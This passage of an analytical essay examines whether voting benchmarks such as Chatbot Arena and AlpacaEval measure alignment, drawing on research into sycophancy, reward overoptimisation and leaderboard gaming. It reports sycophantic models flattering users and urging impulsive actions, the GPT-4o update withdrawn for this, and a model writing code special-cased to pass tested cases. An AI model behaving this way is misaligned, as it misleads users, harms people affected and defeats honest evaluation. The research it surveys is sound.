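In a benchmark with none of these problems, everyone who uses chatbots would vote, nobody would overlook a false statement, and strong preferences would count for more than weak ones. The highest-scoring model would be the one whose answers people like best. It would be the best-aligned model only if alignment means giving people the answers they like.

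### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could be aligned with. They often call for the same answer, but not always. Suppose Maya thinks her brother told their parents about her debts, but it was her cousin who told them. She asks a chatbot to write a message telling her brother that she never wants to speak to him again, though she is hoping for an apology.

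| Target | The system does what... | Result for Maya |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | she tells it to do | A message that cuts her brother off |
| Intentions | she means it to do | A message that says how hurt she is and asks for an apology |
| Revealed preferences | her behaviour suggests she prefers | Whichever draft she picks, which tonight is the cruellest |
| Informed preferences | she would want if she were rational and knew the facts | The same cruel message, sent to her cousin |
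| Interests | is objectively best for her | Advice to wait a day, because she would be lonely without her family |
| Values | it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Help with raising the matter without humiliating anyone |

A benchmark vote is closest to a revealed preference. If two chatbots each wrote a message for Maya, her vote would show which message she liked better that evening. A perfect benchmark would record this without error, but it would not show what she would have chosen if she had known about her cousin, or whether sending the message was fair.

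Gabriel has three main objections to revealed preferences as a target. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, for example because of ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, people who have had little lower their expectations. Speakers of a language that chatbots handle badly might be delighted with a mediocre answer, and their votes would make it look good.

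Gabriel favours the last target, values, partly because moral principles can combine the others. For example, an assistant could follow instructions as long as this doesn't harm anyone. Gabriel thinks people should use a fair process to decide whose principles to adopt, since they will go on disagreeing about morality. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) is more sceptical that any single ideal can unite researchers' different aims for alignment, because work that advances one aim can set back another. In Maya's case, no message can satisfy all six targets, so the principles would at least have to determine which one takes priority.

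### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

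User feedback had favoured the update at two stages. During training, OpenAI rewards a model for answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness and safety. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

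Before the release, OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up rates, usage, and which of two answers users prefer side by side, the same kind of comparison that preference benchmarks use. The users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good too, but none of those it relied on for release decisions measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

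OpenAI admitted in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also said it had paid too little attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Flattery is mostly a nuisance in an answer about a spreadsheet, but it could do lasting damage to someone about to leave a marriage.

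This case is weaker evidence against using preferences as the target than it first appears. OpenAI changed several things at once, tested them on few users, and gave no figures for how strongly those users preferred the update. User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days. So people's immediate reactions favoured the update, though apparently not their reactions over a whole weekend.

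OpenAI's remedies reflect two different ideas of what went wrong. One remedy is to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is still a kind of preference. The other is to test models more thoroughly against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy whether or not users enjoy it.

### How much do people like being agreed with?

Controlled experiments give a clearer picture of what people prefer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 leading models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

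They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the approving chatbot were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and the effects were larger.

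Participants nevertheless rated the approving answers 9–15% higher in quality. In the experiment with real conflicts, they were also 13% more willing to use the approving chatbot again. Many described it as "objective" or "fair" even when it only repeated their own views. The approving chatbot would probably have won on a leaderboard that counted these ratings as votes.

However, the experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. Some participants may simply have disliked being told off, and the disapproving chatbot may have persuaded others to apologise for something that wasn't their fault. Cheng and colleagues considered using neutral answers, but found that people often took them as approval.

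In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots: one that agreed with them, a neutral one that gave several perspectives, and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, compared with the roughly 33% expected by chance.

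This preference is clear but not overwhelming, since 45.4% chose a chatbot that did not flatter them. People who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the agreeable chatbot scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but no higher for practical advice or new perspectives. A benchmark based on which answer gave better advice might therefore rank the two about equally, while one based on which answer people preferred would rank the agreeable chatbot higher.

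### Effects that appear later

Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. At the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, but they no longer felt that the people in their lives understood them much better than the chatbot did.

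The difference is small, and three weeks is a short time. But throughout the study, people with the agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. A benchmark that collected a vote after every conversation would have ranked the agreeable chatbot higher to the end, because people weren't rating what was harmed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to judge or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

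In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were lower when users had already acted on what Claude wrote and regretted it. Some had sent messages Claude drafted and later felt that "it wasn't me". Users who give ratings may not be typical, and the higher ratings could mean that some people want to hand over their decisions. But the lower ratings after regret suggest that the timing of a rating can matter as much as who gives it.

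Asking people to vote again a month later would catch some of these effects, but it would not help if the chatbot had changed what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences partly form during conversations with AI systems, so satisfying them can't be the whole of alignment. Even if a benchmark measured preferences perfectly, a chatbot could raise its score either by giving people better answers or by gradually getting them used to flattery.

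### Effects on other people

Measuring users' preferences leaves out those of other people affected, such as Maya's brother, who receives the message she sends. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving answer, compared with 50% after an approving one. The other person might have valued an apology far more than the participant valued the flattery.

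Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called a user's partner or relative "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship after hearing only the user's side. The user might rate such an answer highly, and might even benefit from it if the description happened to be right, but the person described had no chance to reply.

It isn't certain that agreeable chatbots turn people against each other. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users blamed the other person no more after one conversation with an agreeable chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared approving chatbots with disapproving ones, so part of the effect they found may come from disapproving chatbots making people more apologetic. They also measured willingness to make amends, which can change even if blame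 does not.

Some effects are delayed and spread over many people. A patient with a cold may want antibiotics, which don't work against viruses. If a doctor prescribes them, the patient leaves satisfied, but unnecessary prescriptions help bacteria become resistant, and years later someone else may have an infection that is harder to treat. A perfect survey of patients' satisfaction would miss this harm. A chatbot that helps millions of people write slightly misleading job applications could do similar damage, since each user gains a little and employers gradually stop trusting applications.

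*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that even coherent, legitimate human preferences often lead whole societies into decline. It cites past societies that ruined their environment and elites that enriched themselves at everyone else's expense. The environmental cases support the argument, because people can prefer choices that slowly destroy what they depend on. The elites are a poor example, because the harm came from ignoring most people's preferences.

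### The case against preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that the problem lies in treating preferences as the target at all. They reject four assumptions that they find in much of alignment research:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a single quantity, called utility, that sums up their preferences.
2. A rational agent, human or artificial, maximises its expected utility.
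3. To align an AI system with one person is to satisfy that person's preferences.
4. To align it with many people is to satisfy their combined preferences.

Their argument against the first is that preferences are not basic, because people work them out from reasons and values. A preference alone leaves out those reasons. Suppose two voters choose a short, blunt answer over a long, evasive one, one voter because it is honest and the other because it is short. Their votes are identical, but they will disagree if the next choice is between a long, honest answer and a short, evasive one. No one could have predicted this from their first votes.

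They also argue that people's preferences can have gaps. Lena may be unable to say whether she would rather be a nurse or a violinist. If she thought the jobs were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for nursing would make her prefer it. It probably wouldn't, so she neither prefers one job nor considers them equal. A single utility scale can't represent such gaps, because it must rate one job higher or both the same. Bradley–Terry ratings have the same limitation.

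The second assumption rules out gaps like Lena's, supposedly because they make people easy to exploit. Lena might give up nursing with the extra $500 for the violin, since she doesn't prefer either. She might then give up the violin for nursing without the $500, for the same reason, and end up worse off than she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down, so she can be perfectly rational without a complete set of preferences. They add that utility theory only explains how to pursue a goal, and can't show whether the goal is acceptable.

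In their view, the third assumption fails because a person's preferences change with time and context and may be unacceptable. The fourth has the same problems, and people also disagree with each other. It also combines different kinds of preference. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that writes stories copied from living authors, but still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't.

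Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single preference score works reasonably well for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or buying groceries, where people can usually weigh cost against comfort or quality. They object to using such a score for an assistant that helps with every part of someone's life.

### Norms for a good assistant

Their alternative is to align each AI system with norms suited to its social role. A good doctor considers what patients want but doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold, and a good teacher doesn't give every student an A. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it should:

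- admit when it is unsure what the user wants
- leave hard choices to the user and help them to choose with good information
- respect the user's deeper values, and let these change without manipulating them
- respect other people, and refuse to harm them directly.

Such an assistant might ask Maya how she knows it was her brother. It would treat the decision to break off contact as hers, but it might try to talk her out of a message written only to hurt.

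On this view, votes are still useful as evidence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers who ask people which answer is more helpful, truthful or harmless are really asking how well each answer meets a norm. Benchmark designers could make this explicit by asking voters which answer a good assistant would give. Voters might still favour flattery, but the wording of the question would no longer encourage them to.

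The obvious difficulty is who decides what a good assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms. This seems to bring preferences back in, but a preference about a rule is different from a preference about an answer. Maya might pick the cruellest message tonight and still support a rule that assistants shouldn't help people humiliate each other, because she could be the target next time.

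Norms can also be too vague to test. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes Gabriel's definition of values for this. It proposes defining values as the criteria people use when they choose, excluding any that are only a means to something else. Researchers can ask people about these criteria directly. An answer such as "I wanted her to know I was listening" is much more useful for guiding the next conversation than a vote for answer B.

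### Could informed preferences be the target instead?

A defender of preferences can reply that most of these objections apply only to uninformed preferences. If Maya knew the facts, she would leave her brother alone. If users had known how three weeks of flattery would affect them, more might have chosen the neutral chatbot. Most people also care about others to some extent, so their informed preferences would take some account of the people their choices affect.

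This reply has serious philosophical support. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* answers critics who doubt that people have informed preferences, that anyone could work out what they are, or that they matter morally, though it accepts that the theories still face significant problems. But these theories are about welfare, meaning what is good for a person. If the defence succeeds, it shows that satisfying Maya's informed preferences would be good for Maya, which doesn't settle what an assistant owes her cousin.

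Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, points out that someone can be perfectly informed and still want to hurt people. A defender could respond by counting everyone's informed preferences, including the cousin's. The cousin probably minds being humiliated more than Maya would enjoy it, which would rule out the cruel message, but not if Maya enjoyed it enough. Some people will accept that result, while others think a wish to humiliate someone should count for nothing, however strong it is, and better measurement can't resolve that moral disagreement.

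Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a "partial solution" because some changes of mind don't come from learning anything. Someone may prefer a life of travel before having children and strongly prefer being a parent afterwards. Neither preference is better informed, so the informed-preference standard doesn't determine which one an assistant should serve. This matters most for advice about major life choices, because for a request like fixing a spreadsheet, what people want now is usually what they would want on reflection.

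Both sides of this debate agree that a vote on a single answer is not the target. Defenders of informed preferences need to know what voters would want if they had all the facts and time to reflect, and most voters have neither. Benchmark organisers could measure how much difference this makes by asking some voters to choose again a week later, or after reading the other person's side of the story, and counting how many change their minds.

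## What happens when developers train for the benchmark?

A high ranking on Arena brings publicity and customers, so developers have good reason to train models to win votes. But a measure usually becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. This is the Goodhart effect, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in British monetary policy in the 1970s.

### Quality and style

Suppose a model's score has two parts:

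score = quality + style

Quality is what the benchmark's designers want to measure, and style is any irrelevant trait that judges happen to like. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show how much of a high score is likely to be quality. If the two parts vary independently and follow bell curves,

expected lead in quality = lead in score × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(style))

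where V is the variance, a measure of how much the models differ. If the variance is 9 for quality and 1 for style, a model that scores 10 points above average is probably about 9 points above average in quality. Someone who picks the top model from a varied list therefore mostly gets quality. Among several versions of one model, though, quality may vary no more than style does, and then only half of any lead is quality.

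Developers can deliberately change both the quality and the style of a model's answers, and style often takes less work to change. Suppose the first point of quality takes one day of work, the second two days, the third three days and so on, while each point of style takes three days. A developer who wants the highest score will spend six days gaining three points of quality and then work only on style, because a fourth point of quality would take four days. After 30 days the score is up by 11 points, but only 3 of them are quality. Spending all 30 days on quality would have raised the score by 7 points, all of them quality.

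In this example, quality stops improving but never falls. In other cases it can fall, if the style does harm past some point. For instance, a few headings make a long answer easier to read, but a heading above every sentence makes it harder.

### Experiments on overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues also tested what happens when training for a score goes too far. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its choices. They then optimised a small GPT-3 model for the smaller reward models' scores and used the large reward model to score its answers. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, a simpler method that generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

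The score from the small reward model kept rising. The score from the large one, which counted as the true score, rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is how fast the true score rises at first, and β is how quickly the gains wear off. The true score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

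If style were just random variation, as in the formula with variances, it would have slowed the gains but not reversed them. Gao and colleagues think the true score fell mainly because the answers became unlike any in the small reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model will keep scoring longer answers higher, even after the extra length has stopped helping.

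Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. But the experiment leaves out another source of error, which is that real people sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want.

Later work found the same rise and fall with DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used a win rate judged by GPT-4 as the true score. Adding a length correction to the training did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

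More votes help, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a model can really improve by training on comparisons. The limit is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far training may move the model from its starting point (the square of d above). Their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from Arena's users, fitted this rule closely. If K is large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. Letting the model move further without collecting more comparisons brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

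These experiments run thousands of automatic optimization steps against a reward model, whereas a developer who watches a public leaderboard gets far less feedback. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such failures, finds the two situations similar in structure but doesn't assume they share a cause.

### Writing for the judge

Developers can also raise a score by finding out which properties the judge favours. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared about 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena on 29 properties, such as politeness, length and number of errors, and estimated how much each property affected the choices of people and 32 language models. People tended to favour answers that supported their opinions and to dislike answers that admitted the model's limits. If two answers differed only in their number of severe errors, people would choose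 the one with fewer about 63% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo about 76%.

The researchers then told four chatbots to write answers with the three properties that a particular judge liked best for that kind of request. The table shows each chatbot's win rate against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline on AlpacaEval 2.0, before and after this instruction.

| Chatbot | Judge: GPT-3.5 Turbo | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | Judge: people |
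|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 → 81.9 | 50.0 → 50.8 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.7 → 42.5 | 9.2 → 11.9 | 23.8 → 25.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 42.7 → 55.6 | 13.9 → 13.3 | 35.0 → 38.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 17.1 → 31.6 | 10.3 → 11.0 | 28.8 → 28.8 |

The largest gain, 31.94 points, came from writing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weak judge that AlpacaEval 2.0 doesn't normally use. With GPT-4 Turbo, the usual judge, the same chatbot gained only 0.76 points. Two of the paper's authors served as the human judges and used just 80 instructions, so the largest gain in the human-judged results amounts to three more wins.

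Lowering a score was easier than raising it. When GPT-4 Turbo had to write with the properties that judges liked least, its score fell 28 points when it was its own judge and 15 points when people judged. Good chatbots probably already write much as judges like, so they have little room to raise their scores.

On MT-Bench's ten-point scale, instructions alone raised scores by at most 0.37 points and lowered them by at most 0.59. The largest drop was for a chatbot that followed the properties the judge liked least. Training had more effect, raising the score of a small model, Alpaca 7B, by up to 0.74. Other researchers have obtained high scores from LLM judges with answers that had no real content.

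### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case on Arena itself involves Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's announcement gave the rating of "an experimental chat version", which scored 1,417 and ranked second. The version people could download was different, and it ranked 32nd when Arena, then called LMArena, tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

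LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied a separate accusation, that it had trained on test questions. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

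The fall from second to 32nd makes the released version look worse than it was. Many models had nearly equal ratings, and Maverick scored 49 on an index of seven standard tests, just behind GPT-4o at 50. Meta's customisation probably changed the model's manner much more than its abilities.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, makes such a swap harder. A developer that wants a public score shortly before releasing a model must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. A developer may still tune a model for votes, as long as it releases that model.

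### How much does private testing help?

Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. They examined data on 2 million contests and 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The group began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

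A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same small model twice. It got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can choose the higher of two noisy scores gains from the noise.

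The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink towards zero as new votes came in.

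The gain from luck alone depends on the number of votes. In the test with identical models, the margin of error was about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical models would on average be rated about 21 points too high. More votes narrow the margin, so LMArena's lower figure of 11 points is plausible. Even that gain could move a model up several places, because the leading models are so close together.

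Real differences between versions of a model can also affect their scores, in addition to luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, and the versions scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena sees no harm in testing several versions, because it considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's purpose. But the higher-scoring version here was not clearly better overall.

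LMArena also rejected the claim that it had an unstated policy of favouring a few companies. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and said any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. But it promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests the earlier rules had not made it clear. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

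"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena publish every private result and limit each developer to testing about three versions at a time. Arena's 2026 policy adopts neither recommendation. It still lets developers see results for unreleased models privately, but it marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because voters liked the model's style, since new voters will probably like it too.

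### Who gets the data?

Developers can also learn from the conversations their models have on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests.

LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of those models. It also objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of contests, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because the two sides use "open" differently. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

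Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7B model with different shares of Arena data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B to test how much the data help.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena's objection that Arena-Hard is not Arena applies here. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model was fitting the benchmark rather than improving in general. But MMLU scores also hardly changed when training on 3,000 conversations made LLaMA a far more useful chatbot, so MMLU probably wouldn't detect a real gain in helpfulness. A better test would be to ask people who don't use Arena to compare the three versions on their own tasks.

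Extra votes may also help less than the shares suggest. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, a developer with a million comparisons could gain only about 10% more than one with 100,000. The rule doesn't cover the data's other benefit, which is knowing what Arena's visitors tend to ask.

Singh and colleagues also found that LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. If the mix of prompts changes, a retired model's old votes no longer show how it would do, which can distort the remaining models' ratings. LMArena responded in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* with a public list of models retired from June 2025 onwards and a promise to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, though not necessarily the conversations.

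### Do fresh prompts and hidden tests work?

Arena has an advantage over a fixed test because its visitors keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't just train a model to memorise the answers. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which some models scored up to 8% lower on a new version of a well-known mathematics test, presumably because they had seen the old questions or very similar ones.

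Some of Arena's prompts are repeats, though. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena later limited votes on repeated prompts, which reduces this problem. But even if every prompt were new, a model could learn which tone and format voters like.

Hidden tests have a similar limit, since developers learn about a test each time they use it to choose between versions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends private tests that are regularly updated. Hidden tests are still useful because overfitting can happen without any intent to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and the system kept each new program that scored higher on a set of tested cases. Some of these programs had special code for those cases and were slow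 or wrong on others. A case held back until the end exposed the problem.

A program for a graphics chip has to produce the right output, so a hidden test case can show that it fails. But a hidden set of preference prompts usually has the same judge as the public set. If GPT-4 Turbo gives higher scores to long answers on the public prompts, it will do the same on the hidden ones. To detect overfitting to the judge, the hidden test needs different judges as well as different prompts.

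### Can style control solve the problem?

Style control, which estimates ratings without the effects of length and formatting, lowered the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth, still far above the released version's 32nd. The two versions may have differed in real quality, or in traits that the correction didn't cover. Developers who know which features Arena corrects for can train for others, such as agreeing with the user, which Li and colleagues found people like.

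Arena can correct for new tricks as it notices them, but some corrections would remove things people really want. In November 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking* still described preference-based evaluations as vulnerable to manipulation.

### Is training for votes simply improvement?

LMArena replied to its critics that any sizeable gain in rating "has to come from substantial model improvements". If users prefer the new answers, developers have given them something they want.

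*CodeReviewBench* (2026) makes a similar argument about a benchmark that ranks automatic code reviewers by how often programmers act on their suggestions. The most sophisticated way to game it would be to make suggestions that more programmers act on, which is what the benchmark is meant to encourage. This is a good defence when following a suggestion takes effort and programmers can see whether it worked. It is weaker for Arena, where a vote takes a second and the voter may never find out that the preferred answer was wrong. Even for code review, the paper recommends using the scores alongside other kinds of evaluation.

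Training for votes therefore most clearly improves a model when voters can judge the result well, as with a poem or a shorter email. The improvement is least clear when voters can't check the answer or when they enjoy something that is bad for them, as with the flattering GPT-4o update. Arena's fact-checks are consistent with this: most companies' models became more popular without becoming steadily more factual. That doesn't prove those companies traded accuracy for votes, since their models may have improved in ways that fact-checks don't measure.

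There is little direct evidence from 2026 on how much training for votes has weakened the link between votes and ability. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) compares 106 models and finds a correlation of 0.66 between their average Arena vote results and an index of other benchmarks. Votes evidently still contain a good deal of information about ability. But a single correlation, which probably covers weak and strong models together, can't show whether the link is weakening. Calculating it separately for each year's models would be a simple way to find out.

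## When can a narrow benchmark still track alignment progress?

One defence of reporting a single preference score is that it tracks alignment, so a model with a clearly higher score is probably also more honest and safer. This defence doesn't require the benchmark to cover everything alignment involves, and hardly anyone would claim that AlpacaEval's 805 instructions do.

### The argument for a proxy

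At full strength, the argument has five premises:

1. Researchers can't measure alignment directly.
2. They need cheap comparisons that they can repeat many times.
3. The benchmark samples a wide variety of instructions.
4. Models that score higher on it also tend to be better in the other ways that matter.
5. Nobody has tuned the models in the comparison to the benchmark's quirks.

If all five are true, a higher score is good evidence of better alignment, however much the benchmark leaves out.

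Many papers on training methods rely on this argument without spelling it out. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) describe alignment as making models conform to "humans' ethical standards and quality preferences", but they compare kinds of training data by AlpacaEval alone. They chose it because its instructions are varied, it is affordable and easy to replicate, and it correlates well with Chatbot Arena. *MixDPO* (2026) uses AlpacaEval win rates to measure "overall alignment performance" and justifies this by their high correlation with human judgements. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) is more cautious. It tests written principles that cover safety and tone as well as following instructions, and calls AlpacaEval "suboptimal" for this because the benchmark is mainly about following instructions, but still accepts it as a preliminary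 test.

Researchers largely cannot measure alignment as a whole. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, call its evaluation "both under-specified and multi-dimensional". But researchers can test parts of it, such as whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Having a proxy is a poor reason to skip an existing test.

Developers need inexpensive ways to compare models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that developers see benchmarks as quick and inexpensive and may run them regularly while building a model. In *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), Yang, Xu and colleagues compared 14 versions of each of two small models. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues collected 12,190 human votes to rate 12 models. At that rate, rating Yang's 28 versions would take about 28,000 votes.

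AlpacaEval's own instructions are fairly varied, but researchers often change the test and keep the name. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), for example, replaces both the judge and the opponent:

| Test | Instructions | Judge | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Yang and colleagues | 805 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
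| *MixDPO* | 425 from each of its own datasets | GPT-4 Turbo | The model before preference training |
| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* | 805 | GPT-4.1 mini | The model before preference training |

Some of these changes are sensible. For example, comparing a model with its own earlier version shows what the training added. But AlpacaEval's published correlation with human votes applies to the original instructions, judge and opponent, so it is weak evidence that a test with different ones would match human votes.

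### Why chained correlations are weak evidence

The most important premise is that higher-scoring models are also better in other ways. Researchers often support it in two steps: the benchmark correlates with human votes, and votes correlate with something people value, so the benchmark should correlate with that too. This doesn't follow. If the first correlation is a and the second is b, the correlation between the benchmark and the valued quality can be anything from

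ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.9 with votes, and votes correlate at 0.5 with a test of truthfulness. The benchmark's correlation with truthfulness may then lie anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83, because the bounds are 0.9 × 0.5 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.5²)), or about 0.45 ± 0.38.

*Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* derives this by splitting each score into a part that the votes predict and a remainder. The predicted parts contribute ab to the correlation. The rest of the correlation depends on how the two remainders are related, which can't be determined from a and b. The remainders can add or subtract at most the square root.

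If the LLM judge scores confident answers even higher than voters do, and confident models make more false claims than their votes would suggest, the remainders move in opposite directions and the correlation falls towards 0.07. If the judge instead marks down errors that voters miss, the correlation rises towards 0.83.

The third correlation is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1. When a and b are equal, both must be above about 0.71 (*when is correlation transitive*). Liu and colleagues measured a correlation of only about 0.75 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and votes. With a at 0.75 and b still at 0.5, the third correlation could be anywhere from −0.20 to 0.95.

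The same post adds that correlation is transitive on average, so the product ab is a reasonable guess for a researcher who knows nothing about the remainders. Piérard writes in *Toolkit* that the formula also works for rank correlations. But all the correlations must come from the same set of models, and published arguments often combine correlations from different sets.

### Why do so many scores rise together?

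A better argument for the proxy than the chain is that models' scores on very different tests tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. The median is 0.68 for tests of different kinds, not much lower than the 0.79 for tests of the same kind.

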